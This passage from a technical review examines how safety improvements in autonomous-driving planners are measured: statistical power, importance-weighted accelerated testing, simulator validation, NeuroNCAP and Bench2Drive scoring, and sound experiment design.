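Showing that one policy is safer than another takes even more driving. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved crash rate at the usual 5 percent significance level, both policies have to drive far enough for the old one to crash about 46 times. At one crash per 100,000 kilometres, that is 4.6 million kilometres each. Detecting a 20 percent reduction, which is about what resampling achieved in Waymo's experiment, would take about 35 million kilometres each.

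### What accelerated testing assumes

Accelerated testing makes dangerous behaviour more common in simulation, then uses importance weights to correct the result. D2RL used this approach to make some highway tests about 2,000 times faster. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the surroundings as an opponent that learns to make the agent fail. In a simple grid world where the agent failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes, this method's estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation.

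Engineers can only estimate how likely each action is in natural traffic by using a model, and the weights are correct only if those estimates are. Suppose the model's drivers make a dangerous cut-in at 1 in 10,000 opportunities, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. Each crash after a cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If 10,000 opportunities produce 50 crashes, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one crash per 200,000 opportunities. But if real drivers cut in twice as often as the model's drivers, the true rate is one per 100,000. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

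### Checking the traffic model against real crashes

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes the University of Michigan's roundabout simulator, one of the few traffic models that researchers have compared with real crash records. It reproduces a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, where roadside sensors recorded the vehicles' paths. The real crash rate was 1.21 per 10,000 kilometres, and the rate in about 15,000 hours of simulation was 1.25.

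This match is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers tuned the simulator to produce it. A neural network proposes each vehicle's next movement. If the movement would cause a crash, the program lets it happen with probability p and otherwise corrects it. After each trial, the researchers update p:

new p = old p × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

For example, if a probability p of 0.5 gave 6.05 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, the next trial would use 0.1. Each type of crash then gets its own probability, so the mix of crash types also matches by design.

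Statistics that the researchers did not tune the simulator to match are better evidence. The simulator came close to the real figures for crash severity, post-encroachment times and the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart, but the real figures come from the same roundabout that supplied the network's training data. The researchers also modelled a German roundabout, but only to check ordinary driving.

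Small errors in such a model can make an automated vehicle look safer than it is. In the paper's example, the distances between simulated vehicles at the roundabout's entrance differ from the real ones, so a simulated driver who fails to yield hits another car less often than in reality. According to the paper, people may also drive differently around automated vehicles, but the simulator was trained only on traffic among human drivers.

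### What NeuroNCAP measures

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, adapted the European crash-avoidance tests for new cars to planners that drive from camera images. They chose 14 recorded sequences from nuScenes, removed the moving road users and put one vehicle back on a collision course. If the planner's vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. There are three types of scenario:

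- In stationary scenarios, a vehicle is standing in the lane, and the planner can brake or steer around it.
- In frontal scenarios, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the planner has to steer away.
- In side scenarios, a vehicle crosses the lane, and the planner can brake or swerve slightly and speed past.

Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. The overall collision rate is the average of the rates for the three types. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

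4 · max(0, 1 − vᵢ / vᵣ)

Here vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is what it would have been if the planner had done nothing. Reducing the impact speed from 15 to 5 metres per second therefore scores about 2.7.

Two planners with similar average crash rates can differ widely in individual scenarios. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a simple rule that brakes for any object in the vehicle's path less than two seconds away. With this rule, the vehicle crashed in 9.6 percent of stationary runs and in every frontal and side run, for an average of 69.9 percent. With the learned planner UniAD in its original setting, the average was almost the same (68.7 percent), but the vehicle crashed in 34.8 percent of stationary runs, 92.4 percent of frontal runs and 78.8 percent of side runs.

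NeuroNCAP's collision rate does not estimate how often a planner would crash on real roads. The three scenario types count equally however often they occur in traffic, no scenario involves a pedestrian, and the other vehicle never reacts. Every scene also contains a real threat, so the test cannot detect whether a planner brakes unnecessarily when another vehicle drifts harmlessly. Ljungbergh and colleagues describe doing well on the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

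A large number of runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. Theocharous and colleagues ran each planner 2,000 times, on 100 variations of each of 20 scenarios. A collision rate of 52.7 percent would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point if all the runs were independent, but about 11 points if all variations of a scenario ended the same way. Testing two planners on the same scenarios removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison.

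### Why SparseDrive has different starting rates

Seyam and colleagues reported that SparseDrive, before any fine-tuning, collided in 28.0 percent of NeuroNCAP runs, while Theocharous and colleagues reported 52.7 percent. A table in *ColaVLA* (2025) gives 93.9 percent, but that paper is not entirely reliable because it lists its own model's collision rate as 36.8 percent in the table and 42.5 percent in the text.

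The two 2026 studies probably tested the same version of SparseDrive, since both found an average distance of 0.61 metres from the human path and a collision rate of about 0.1 percent in ordinary nuScenes driving. The difference between their NeuroNCAP results therefore more likely comes from how each team ran the planner in that test.

At least two thirds of the difference between the two averages comes from the stationary scenarios. Seyam and colleagues report a score of 4.935 out of 5 there. Every collision lowers a run's score by at least one point, so SparseDrive can have crashed in at most 6.5 percent of those runs. Theocharous and colleagues report a collision rate of 56.3 percent.

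Post-processing, which adjusts the planned path to avoid objects the planner has detected, also helps most in stationary scenarios. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that it reduced UniAD's collision rate from 87.8 to 34.8 percent in stationary scenarios, but only from 98.4 to 92.4 percent in frontal ones. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a collision rate of 46.1 percent for its planner BridgeAD-S. *ColaVLA* lists this as the result with post-processing, compared with 76.2 percent without it.

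SparseDrive has a built-in rescoring step that makes it less likely to choose a path on which it predicts a collision. In open-loop tests, *SparseDrive* (2024) found that rescoring lowered the collision rate from 0.12 to 0.08 percent, whereas post-processing raised it to 0.30 percent. Seyam and colleagues ran the planner as released, but Theocharous and colleagues do not specify their settings. Different rescoring or post-processing would explain why the gap is largest in stationary scenarios, but neither study confirms this.

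Results from before and after fine-tuning are comparable within each study if the settings stayed the same. But even the relative improvements are not comparable between the studies, because about half of the improvement that Theocharous and colleagues measured came from stationary scenarios, which SparseDrive already handled well in the other study.

Scoring rules also matter in Bench2Drive, which tests planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator and has two sets of rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that the planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under one set and 73.86 under the other. The stricter rules multiply the score by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. A policy that finishes a route with only two slow-driving infractions therefore scores 49, less than the 60 it would get if its only infraction were hitting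 a vehicle once. The other rules report slow driving separately, so the same policy would score 100. A study of oversampling should report both scores, since excessive caution is a likely side effect.

### A sound test design

A good experiment would compare three policies: one with no extra training, one trained further on ordinary driving, and one trained further on the same amount of dangerous driving. The last two would train for the same number of steps, and engineers would use separate scenes to decide when to stop. Comparing those two would then measure the effect of the dangerous data apart from the effect of longer training.

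Engineers should also repeat the training several times with different random seeds. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive's final collision rate was 19.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 31 percent. The interval is wide because there were only three training runs and their results varied a lot. Five runs with the same spread would narrow it to about 13 to 25 percent. Repeating only the test with different seeds doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

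All the policies should then drive in closed loop through both dangerous scenes from a second generator and a random sample of ordinary driving with traffic that reacts. Some of the dangerous scenes should involve a type of hazard absent from training. For instance, engineers could remove every side conflict from the training data, test on side conflicts, and repeat the experiment with another hazard.

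The table compares the two NeuroNCAP studies with the Waymo resampling experiment by Bronstein and colleagues.

| Requirement | Seyam and colleagues | Theocharous and colleagues | Bronstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type absent from training | Partly | No | No |
| Second generator for testing | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, trained on recordings |
| Ordinary scenes | Open loop only | Open loop only | Closed loop |
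| Equal training budgets | Yes, 50 scenes per method | No | Yes, for the random and hardest tenths |
| Several training runs | Three | None reported | Ten |
| Control with ordinary data | No | No | Yes, a random tenth |

Seyam and colleagues partly meet the first requirement by accident. Almost none of the attacks they generated against DiffusionDrive were head-on, yet training on them raised its score in frontal scenarios from 3.22 to 3.86. This suggests that some of what it learned carried over to a hazard that was rare in that training, although slower impacts can also raise the score.

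Their recovery scenes, which have no attacker, are their closest equivalent to a control with ordinary data. Such a control is necessary because the effect of ordinary data is hard to predict. Ordinary data produced most of the improvement in *OpenLongTail*, but scenes without attacks did not help at all in the highway study by Zeng and colleagues.

### Evidence from the road

No public road data isolate the effect of oversampling. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers its whole system, and the University of Michigan's 90 percent improvement comes from a test facility. Comparing a fleet's crash rate before and after a software update would not isolate the effect either, because developers may change the model, the data and the safety checks together.

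A fleet operator could measure the effect by randomly assigning vehicles in the same area to two versions of the software that differ only in how their training data was sampled. Suppose the old version crashes once per 829,000 kilometres, the human rate of police-reported crashes that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. Detecting a halved crash rate would then take about 38 million kilometres per version, which is feasible for a fleet like Waymo's that has driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres). Detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 290 million kilometres per version, so testing both would take nearly twice the distance Waymo has driven.

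Near misses would accumulate faster than crashes, but their count could be misleading. A policy that learns to turn crashes into near misses may have more near misses as it becomes safer.
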